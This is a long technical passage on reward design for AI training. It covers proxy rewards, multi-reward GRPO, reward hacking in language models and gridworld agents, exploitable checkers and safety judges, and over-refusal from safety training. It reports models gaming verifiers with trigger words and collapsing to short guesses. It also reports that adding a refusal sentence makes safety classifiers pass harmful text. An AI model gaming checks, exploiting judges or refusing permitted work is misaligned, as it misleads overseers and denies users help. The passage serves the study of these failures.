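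A trade-off proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the feasible region has an unusual shape. The region must contain a point such that no other feasible point is at least as good in every attribute, and no other feasible point is at least as bad in every attribute. A rhombus tilted so that two of its corners lie at the top left and bottom right has two such points. Cross and colleagues call this possible but not very natural.

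### How likely a harmful proxy is

The theorem proves that harmful trade-off proxies exist, but not that designers are likely to train an agent on one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training produces. They consider a distribution that favours simple functions, but the probability it assigns to any particular function can be almost anything, depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

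Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a world with continuous states, a catastrophic proxy exists however closely the designers require the agent's values to match human values, so long as they allow some small chance of a mismatch. They build this artificial worst case by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the worst possible state. A test on randomly chosen states would almost certainly miss the spike, but they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about proxies in general, that whether one causes harm depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

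*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does use probabilities. It treats the true reward as random and calculates how much information about it a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to stay above a safety threshold on average. The minimum is D/p bits, where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, and D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of optimising an unrelated reward.

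If the threshold is 0.5 and optimising an unrelated reward is worth about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. If p is one in a trillion, it needs 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect p to be tiny in practice. For a coding agent, for example, an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, and any particular history is very hard to bring about.

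The calculation also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a reward, but the groups are still independent of each other. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, so the real requirement could be much lower.

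Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, however small the amount of information, some proxy with that much information, optimised to some limited degree, does better on average than the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Training at w = 0.2 also helped at first, raising the true objective from 2 to 8 before the path reached the wall.

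## Why training can favour the easier reward

An agent that learns by trial and error can also collect one of its rewards long before it learns to earn the other. One version of the courier robot had a correct signal and a large enough weight, but the robot almost never finished picking up the papers, so training had nearly nothing to reinforce. Most of the recent evidence on this problem comes from language models, because developers now train them on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short or harmless answer.

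### Scoring answers against each other

Developers often train these models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a reward r. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The strength of this push depends on each answer's advantage,

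A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation. The group mean takes the place of the critic's estimate in actor-critic methods.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and the two correct ones earn 1 point each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If correct answers earned 100 points, the mean and standard deviation would be 100 times as large, so the advantages would stay the same. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

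### When one reward varies more

With two rewards, the usual practice is to add them and compute the advantages from the total. Only differences within a group count, so the reward that varies more has more influence. For large groups, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between each reward Rᵢ and the advantage:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ).

σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. For two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of √1.01 ≈ 1.005. The correlations are then 0.995 and 0.0995, so the advantage reflects almost only the first reward.

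A normative reward can easily vary less than the task reward. If it is 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation, and 99% of answers comply, its standard deviation is about 0.1. A violation still scores a full point less than the compliant answers in its group, but about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no violation, so the model learns nothing about the norm from them.

MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, much as variance voting does for moral theories. If two rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their units.

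Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
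| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, and the GRPO model learned to avoid them by writing in English. Similarly, when the task was translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the untrained model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO.

Improving the reward worked nearly as well as improving the training method. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the GRPO figure fell to 1.2%. They also trained models on two conflicting rewards, one from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and one for staying close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome, but a model that had learned nothing would have had nearly the same scores.

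Adding the rewards before standardising them can also hide how many rewards an answer earned. Suppose a model writes two answers, each of which can earn two yes-or-no rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO gives the same advantages whether the answers' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better answer in the second case earned both rewards. Standardising each reward separately makes the advantages in the second case twice as large as in the first.

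*CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that correlations between rewards also change the size of the updates, because the variance of a total includes the covariances of its parts. Suppose two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, a 1-point lead in the total gives an advantage of 0.71. If their correlation is −0.9, the total varies much less, and the same lead gives an advantage of 2.24. GRPO therefore amplifies small differences in the total most when the task and normative rewards are strongly negatively correlated.

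### When one reward is easier to earn

Standardising corrects for how much the rewards vary, but not for how hard each one is to earn. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, models often maximise it regardless of the weights. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes a mild case, where a reward for correct formatting may reach its maximum early and dilute the reward for accuracy. However, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a reward that every answer in the group earns cancels out. Any dilution must therefore come from groups where some answers still have the wrong format.

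Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse the problem with a small model of a single prompt. The primary reward is 1 for a correct answer and the auxiliary reward is 1 for a short one. The agent can guess, work the problem out, or do something useless that earns neither reward. Two numbers describe the first two actions:

- η is the chance that an answer is both correct and short, whichever of the two actions the agent takes.
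- ρ is the chance that working the problem out gives a correct answer when the answer isn't also short.

A guess is always short and is correct with probability η. Working the problem out earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise the answer is long, and it is correct with probability ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, working it out is therefore correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Suppose the true objective is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity:

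| Action | Correct | Short | Sum of rewards | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Work it out | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

Guessing has the higher total reward because a guess always earns the brevity reward, whereas working the problem out doesn't always earn the correctness reward. The difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09, which would be zero only if working the problem out never failed or if every answer earned both rewards.

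Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up guessing under any combined reward f with these properties:

- f treats the two rewards alike, so f(1, 0) = f(0, 1).
- f never falls when either reward rises.
- f pays more for one success than for none.

If η and ρ are both below 1, the probability of guessing approaches 1 from any starting policy that gives every action some chance. This holds for any positive step size and any group of at least two answers. The proof replaces GRPO's random updates with their average and covers only this model, which has three actions and two yes-or-no rewards. The proof does not establish how quickly this happens. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, one starting policy took about a million updates before it guessed 99% of the time.

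The theorem is partly about the objective rather than training, since a perfect optimiser of the sum would also guess. The sum weights correctness and brevity equally, which doesn't match the true objective. If the designers did value brevity as much as correctness, guessing would be the right choice. Guessing is wrong when ρ times the true weight on correctness exceeds the true weight on brevity. With true weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, this holds whenever ρ is above 0.11.

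If a policy initially works the problem out 45% of the time and guesses 5% of the time, GRPO first makes working it out more common. The true objective rises, then falls towards 0.19 as guessing replaces working it out, although the agent optimises the same sum of rewards throughout. This is a Goodhart failure even though both rewards measure exactly what they should.

The proof doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward separately and so gives a short wrong answer and a long correct one different advantages. Li and colleagues computed MO-GRPO's average updates instead. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO also ends up guessing when η is below 0.18. When η is above 0.18, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

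### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues then trained real language models on hard maths problems. The brevity reward paid 1 point for any answer under 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They measured pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct. Qwen3-4B had these results after 500 training steps:

| Training reward | pass@4 | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
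| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| The same two rewards under MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Brevity credit only for correct answers | 0.581 | 175 |

The models trained on the summed reward wrote only a final answer, with no working. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens after this training, while the version trained on correctness alone gave the right answer in 205 tokens. Although they were guessing, the models trained on the summed reward still scored higher than the untrained one, probably because its answers often hit the 512-token limit before reaching a result.

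A solution can be both short and correct. In another test, Qwen3-4B received the auxiliary reward for any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. Training on the sum of the task and auxiliary rewards made essentially all of its answers negative, and pass@4 fell to 0.041. In programming, a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, led Qwen3-1.7B to write programs that exit immediately, and its pass@4 was 0.000.

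Using a larger model didn't reliably prevent this. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 82% of its accuracy with the brevity reward. With the reward for negative answers, it was as accurate as when trained on correctness alone for most of the run, but its accuracy then fell to 6% of that level, so a developer who stopped checking halfway would have missed the drop.

### Why a small weight can fail

In the example above, working the problem out is by far the better action when brevity has a weight of 0.1 and correctness 0.9. Qwen3-4B, trained with these weights, still gave nine-token answers.

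GRPO can favour the easier reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. The short ones earn 0.1 and the others earn 0, so the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043. Each short answer then has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer would have if two of the eight were correct and only correctness were rewarded. Reducing the weight on shortness from 0.1 to 0.001 would not change this advantage. The weight matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer, and there are few of those on hard problems.

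Both the objective and the training method can lead a model to favour the easier reward. Suppose no answer can be both correct and short (η = 0) and working the problem out succeeds 30% of the time. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, working it out gives an average reward of 0.27 and guessing gives 0.1. Yet Li and colleagues calculate that if the policy already guesses 60% of the time, GRPO converges on guessing, even though guessing scores lower on the objective being trained. This happens even when brevity has only a thousandth of the weight of correctness.

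How strongly training favours the easier reward depends on the model. With a reward for negative answers and the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616 and gave negative answers only 4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B gave them 99.9% of the time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.040. The smaller model solves fewer problems, so it produces more groups without a correct answer. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on this model, and the smaller weights only delayed the collapse.

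Dr. GRPO, a variant, does not divide by the standard deviation, so a short wrong answer in the example would have an advantage of only 0.075. In the simple model, a policy trained this way learns to work the problem out whenever the weight on brevity relative to the weight on correctness is below ρ. Li and colleagues trained language models with Dr. GRPO only on the equally weighted sum of the two rewards, where they expected it to fail, and it did. A natural next test would be to put a small weight on brevity, though a weight that suits most problems could still be too large for the hardest ones.

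### Brevity credit only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' own remedy is to make the auxiliary credit depend on the primary reward:

R = R_P · (1 + λ·R_A) / (1 + λ).

R_P is the primary reward, R_A is the auxiliary reward, and λ is positive. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing is now worth 0.10 and working the problem out is worth 0.51. Li and colleagues prove that, with this reward, average GRPO updates converge on working the problem out for any positive λ, provided ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

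Compared with training on correctness alone, this rule made answers 44% shorter but lowered pass@4 by 5 percentage points, to the 0.581 in the table. About 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were still short and wrong after training with the rule, because a model that writes less makes some mistakes it would otherwise have avoided.

The credit for a long correct answer is essential. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding only answers that were both correct and short, and Qwen3-4B went back to nine-token answers, with a pass@4 of 0.219. Under that rule, a long correct answer earns no more than a wrong one, so the model gets no reward for learning to solve the problems.

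Designers also have to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone, then choose the reward that moves the model least from its original behaviour, measured per token. They reason that a shortcut, such as answering every question with a bare number, looks very different from the model's ordinary output. This method selected correctness every time, but it works only if at least one reward has no such shortcut.

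### Which parts apply to norms

Brevity, speed and negative answers aren't norms, and Li and colleagues chose these rewards because they are easy to earn, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence about any particular moral reward. The argument applies whenever a simple behaviour reliably earns one reward and another reward takes skill. A normative reward can be the easy one or the harder one. Refusing every request is an easy way to be harmless, while helping a stranger without abandoning a delivery takes some learning.

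The gating rule is harder to apply because it multiplies the two rewards. If the task reward is primary, an act that follows a norm but earns no task reward gets no reward. The same multiplication left GG-pos, one of the post-office clerks, with no incentive to help customers. It would also give no reward for refusing a harmful request.

The designers could make safety primary instead. With λ = 1, a refusal would earn 0.5 for certain, and a safe, useful answer would earn 1. Suppose an attempt to help is useful whenever it is safe, and earns 0 when it isn't. Helping then has the higher expected reward only if the attempt is safe more than half the time. At λ = 3, the threshold falls to a quarter. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much risk of harm to accept for a useful answer, as designers must with an ordinary weight. The test for choosing the primary reward may not help either, since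 refusals are a normal part of an assistant's output and might not look like a shortcut.

### Refusing as the easy way to be safe

Safety training often makes language models refuse harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. Refusing earns a high safety score on any prompt, and the model doesn't have to work out what the user wants. If every training prompt is harmful, a model can also do very well by always refusing. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) therefore mix in harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness.

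*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed the reward itself to penalise unsafe output in proportion to its severity and to credit helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safe alternative. It reports that models trained this way were substantially more helpful than models trained to refuse, and at least as safe. Part of the evidence is a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, which differ in many ways besides this reward, but controlled experiments supported the same conclusion.

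Kim and Kumar argue that safety-trained models often decide to refuse first and reason afterwards. Their method, SEAR, rewards the model on harmful prompts for harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. For example, the model might start working through a blackmail request, recognise what it is doing, and decline. They hope that a model that has explored what a request could lead to will be better at telling dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

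An automated moderation tool supplies both scores. The reward for harmful reasoning stops rising at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its harmfulness. Kim and Kumar tried three ways of using them:

1. They added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole output. Safe answers were much easier to learn, so that reward levelled off early. The reasoning then kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.
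2. They left out outputs whose answers already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together, and the model could improve its answers by making both safer.
3. They gave the reasoning and the answer separate advantages, and applied each only to its own tokens. Harmful reasoning increased without running out of control, and the answers stayed safe.

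Training does not always favour the easier reward. In the first attempt, once nearly every answer was safe, the safety reward barely varied within a group, so the harder reward determined most of the update.

To compare models, Kim and Kumar measured how often each one withstood attacks designed to extract harmful answers, and how often it complied with harmless prompts that only sound harmful. They combined the two rates into one score:

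| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 |
| Rewards added over the whole output | 0.910 |
| TARS, an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |
| Reward for answer safety, without the reward for harmful reasoning | 0.892 |

The score is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squares), a strange choice for measuring a trade-off because it favours lopsided results. A model that refused everything and withstood every attack would score 0.71, slightly more than one with 70% on both measures. This matters less at a score of 0.930, which requires both rates to be at least 85%. However, the lead over the 0.910 version is small, and each score comes from a single model made by averaging the weights of four training runs.

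Kim and Kumar also replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text. On one set of harmful prompts, the answers' average safety score was 0.901 for SEAR, 0.894 for the version with added rewards and 0.610 for the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B. The moderation tool that supplied the training rewards also graded this test, so any faults in it would affect both. The method assumes that harmful reasoning is acceptable if the final answer is safe, which would be a poor assumption in a product that shows users the reasoning.

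### Habits that come before the safe policy

In over-refusal, the normative reward is the easier one to earn. The reverse happens when a model finds a habit that earns reward before it finds the behaviour its designers want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017.

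In one of them, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track. It earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while a score hidden from the agent measures what the designers intended. The agent can earn the visible reward without completing any laps by repeatedly stepping onto an arrow tile and back off it until the episode ends.

Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward alone. All four settled into the back-and-forth habit. The table compares the two largest with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the game:

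| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | −24 | −23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | −35 | −29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24 | 48 |

The 14B run stopped before it had converged, so more training might have changed its result. In both models the hidden score, which measures the intended result, ended higher than it began but stalled well short of the maximum of roughly 50.

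Completing laps earns only about 2 points more visible reward than going back and forth, but GRPO can turn that small difference into a large advantage because it rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which here numbered four. If three attempts score 22 and a lap scores 24, the lap has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 200. Random variation among the other attempts would weaken this effect, but the same rescaling that made small weights ineffective in the maths experiments could help the designers here. It can't help if no attempt completes a lap. If a model completed one in a thousand attempts, only about 0.4% of groups would include a lap. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never sampled the lap-completing policy, because they could read the grid well enough to go straight for the nearest reward.

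Island Navigation is a clearer example, because its visible reward is also its safety score. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, and the episode ends if it does step in. The agent loses a point with each step, so walking into the water early scores better than wandering without finding the goal. The models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. Only one of three runs with the 14B model reached the goal reliably, scoring about 45, near the maximum. The reward was correct and no second reward competed with it, so the failure came purely from training.

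Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies in their environments:

- Judging individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the bad habit.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the bad habits, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

The last result makes sense if varying individual words rarely adds up to a different plan. A lap requires many consistent moves.

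Telling a model its task has more effect. When Çağatan and Zhao told the untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. They didn't train a model with that instruction, but doing so might produce some completed laps within the groups, which GRPO could then reinforce.

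## Errors and loopholes in the normative signal

A perfect training method produces an agent that is very good at earning its rewards. If the normative reward scores conduct incorrectly, increasing its weight produces more of whatever it measures, which may not be good conduct. The damage from an error depends largely on whether the agent can influence when the error occurs.

### Errors an agent can learn to use

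Suppose the courier's camera checks once, after three steps, whether the papers are off the floor. It randomly misses real help 20% of the time and falsely reports help 10% of the time. A robot that helps therefore gets the bonus 80% of the time, and one that walks past gets it 10% of the time. The normative return gained by helping falls from 0.73 to 0.51, so the threshold weight rises from 1.71 to 2.44. The designers can compensate for these errors by raising w.

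Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of the programs that score language models' answers during training, give the general formula. If the correct reward r* is 0 or 1 and errors are random, the average reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*,

where ρ⁺ is how often the checker rewards a bad answer and ρ⁻ is how often it rejects a good one. The factor in brackets is 0.7 for the camera. If it is negative, bad conduct earns the reward more often than good conduct does, and a larger weight only makes things worse.

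Language models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though the factor is still 0.4 at that rate and the formula predicts only slower learning.

An error is systematic if it depends on what the agent does. The comic-strip classifier made one when it scored taking money above giving it. An agent can learn to trigger such an error, and then increasing the weight on the normative reward won't help. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with decimal arithmetic, where every answer can be checked exactly. Models were trained with a checker that also accepted any response containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report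 that the share of correct answers was 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

When the models inserted "Certainly", they mostly went on reasoning correctly, but when they inserted "python", they also wrote code and made up its output. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as usual.

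Some systematic errors stay hidden until training changes the agent's behaviour. A model that rarely writes "python" will rarely trigger the fault, so the checker looks accurate on a sample of the model's early answers. In another study from the survey, 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers. Few testers would have included many empty answers in a sample.

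*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar divergence in a model trained on legal reasoning. The model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero, and its answers grew by 87 words on average. A faulty reward can also do harm even when bad conduct doesn't earn the most reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a model already tends to produce a bad output, a moderate reward for that output can stall training around it.

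Models seem to exploit more accurate judges less deeply. Across 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.69 between a judge's accuracy and how deeply the model exploited it (95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14).

### A bonus the agent can collect again

A signal can also detect help perfectly and still fail, if the agent can earn the same reward repeatedly. Suppose the courier is five steps from the office, delivery is worth 10 points, and γ = 0.99. Delivering now is worth 10 × 0.99⁵ = 9.51. Suppose also that the designers pay 0.2 points for every step spent helping, and that the robot can keep this up by scattering the papers and gathering them again. Helping forever is worth

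0.2 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.2 × 99 = 19.8,

so the best policy never delivers the parcel. The break-even bonus is 9.51 / 99, or about 0.096 per step. At that level, one more step of help earns exactly what the robot loses by delivering a step later. Above it, another step of help is always worthwhile, however long the robot has been at it.

A larger weight can create this problem. With a bonus of 0.05, the robot delivers at w = 1 and never delivers at w = 2. The discount factor matters just as much:

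| Discount factor | Delivering now | Helping forever at 0.2 per step | Break-even bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.90 | 1.80 | 0.656 |
| 0.99 | 9.51 | 19.8 | 0.096 |
| 0.999 | 9.95 | 199.8 | 0.010 |

Raising γ reduces the reward lost to a detour, but it also makes an endless loop more attractive. With a time limit, the robot still puts off the delivery. If it has 100 steps, it earns the most reward by helping for 95 of them and then going to the office.

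Random errors can have the same effect if the camera checks on every step. If each detection of help is worth 1 point and the camera falsely detects help on 10% of steps, a robot that does nothing earns an average of 0.1 points per step, which is just above the break-even bonus.

Researchers have run into such loops by accident. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

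*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a bonus only once stops it from accumulating, but the bonus can still change which path the agent prefers. A normative reward is meant to change that preference. If the bonus is given only once, the agent's state has to record whether the agent has already received it.

### Penalties and inaction

An agent can't gain normative reward by repeating a penalized act, because a penalty is never above zero. But it can often get zero by doing nothing, so inaction may be its best option when every route to its goal incurs a penalty.

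False alarms can produce the same result when a clean route exists. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a violation on 5% of the steps the robot takes and never when it stands still. With γ = 0.99 and the office five steps away, the expected discounted penalty for the trip is 0.245 times the penalty for one violation. Once the penalty for one violation exceeds about 39 points, the trip's expected penalty is larger than the discounted reward for delivery, 9.51 points, so the robot stays where it is. It then has no recorded violations, and a designer who looked only at violations would think the penalty had worked. Over-refusal in language models is a similar problem.

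The timing of a penalty can also create a loophole. If the designers penalize the robot for every step that the papers remain on the floor, it can stop the penalties either by helping or by ending the episode sooner.

A bonus therefore suits a norm that requires an act, as long as the agent can't collect the bonus repeatedly. For a norm that forbids an act, a penalty is suitable as long as the detector raises few false alarms.

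### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Designers can remove the loop by charging the robot whenever it undoes its good work. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to do this in general. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

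With the first reward undiscounted, the added rewards over an episode of T steps come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. The potential is set to zero wherever an episode ends, so the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy that finishes. In an endless episode, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so the total is again −Φ(s₀) if the potential is bounded. Adding the same constant to every policy's return can't change which policy is best.

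For the courier, let Φ be 1 while the papers are off the floor and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99 the added rewards are:

- +0.99 for picking up the last paper
- −0.01 for each later step with the papers still off the floor
- −1 for scattering them again
- −1 for delivering the parcel, if the papers are off the floor

A robot that picks up the papers and scatters them on the next step gets a total reward of 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps in a loop can still earn positive reward, but no policy can raise its total reward by looping.

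For the same reason, shaping can't make it worthwhile to follow a norm that reduces task reward. A robot that helps once and then delivers also gets a total normative reward of 0, the same as a robot that walks past. The difference between these totals is the denominator of the threshold weight, so no weight is large enough to make helping the better policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that no change to the reward other than shaping and rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. A normative reward meant to change the best policy therefore can't follow their shaping rule everywhere.

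Dropping the penalty at delivery is one way to break it without bringing back the loop. If the potential stays at 1 when the robot delivers with the papers off the floor, the helpful robot keeps γᵀ, or 0.94 for a six-step trip. This is equivalent to a single reward at the end for the state of the floor. A weight above about 0.2 then makes helping the better policy, and a robot that never delivers gets nothing.

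Shaping is still useful when an agent rarely finds the right behaviour by chance, since it can reward progress, but it doesn't always speed up learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents that could see only their surroundings to cross a small grid through the one gap in a wall or a strip of lava. In all 20 runs with a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, the agents went round in loops and failed to learn the task.

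Potential-based shaping worked better on the lava grid when the potential was based on the shortest safe path than when it was based on straight-line distance. With the safe-path potential, agents that could see a seven-by-seven area of squares succeeded 84% of the time, averaged over training, against 56% without shaping. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit and raised the share of early training episodes that ended in lava from 22.5% to 53.3%.

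These potentials were negative and rose to zero at the goal, but the formula also set them to zero in the lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava therefore gave an immediate reward of 0.5, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. The added rewards still cancel over a whole episode, so dying was never the best policy, but the agents had to learn this by dying.

### Classifiers that mistake a refusal for safety

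Developers often train classifiers to recognise harmful responses. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the data behind some of these classifiers. One widely used collection contains 21,286 responses to harmful requests. The model refuses in 10,651 of them, and all of these are labelled harmless. A classifier trained on this data can score well by treating refusal language as proof of safety, even though a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

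Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers from six families. They took responses that people had labelled harmful, added a sentence of refusal, and left the rest unchanged. They then counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with sentences that weren't refusals.

Adding the refusal sentence at the start changed the verdict of WildGuard, which was trained on that collection, for 37.7% of all the harmful responses, compared with 0.7% for the control sentences. WildGuard had detected only 67% of the responses without it, so the refusal reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe responses changed their verdicts on 5.6% and 4.9% of the responses, close to their control rates. This is consistent with the training data causing the problem,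 though the classifiers differ in other ways.

Feng and colleagues then identified the internal components responsible in seven of the classifiers and switched those components off. This reduced the average failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44% and barely changed the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary responses. The weakness therefore seems to be largely separate from the ability to recognise a real refusal.

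### Training against a safety judge

Feng and colleagues added the refusals themselves, so their study can't show whether a model in training would discover the same weakness. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models against safety judges in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Their main judge, a commercial product called Jev, estimates the probability p that a response is harmful, and the model's reward on harmful prompts is 1 − p.

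In a first test on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never labelled a safe response harmful with that much confidence. Two other classifiers each missed about half of the same 30, whereas independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. A common way to save money is to send only a judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, but these 30 would not be sent because Jev was confident about them.

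Lee and colleagues then trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and used separate judges to track the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. These responses became rarer in all 11 runs with the probability as the reward, and the decrease was significant in seven. In the main run on Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. They usually made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training more quickly removed the harm that Jev could detect. A developer who looked only at this share would have concluded that the model was exploiting Jev.

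Rounding Jev's probability to a yes-or-no verdict had a different effect. Confidently passed harm then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, mainly on medical and mental-health prompts. Lee and colleagues note that 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts gave the model nothing to learn from under this reward, compared with 70–75% under the probability, but the cause isn't settled. These are the results for Llama, with two runs per reward:

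| Reward | Successful attacks | Refusals of borderline prompts | Preferred to the untrained model |
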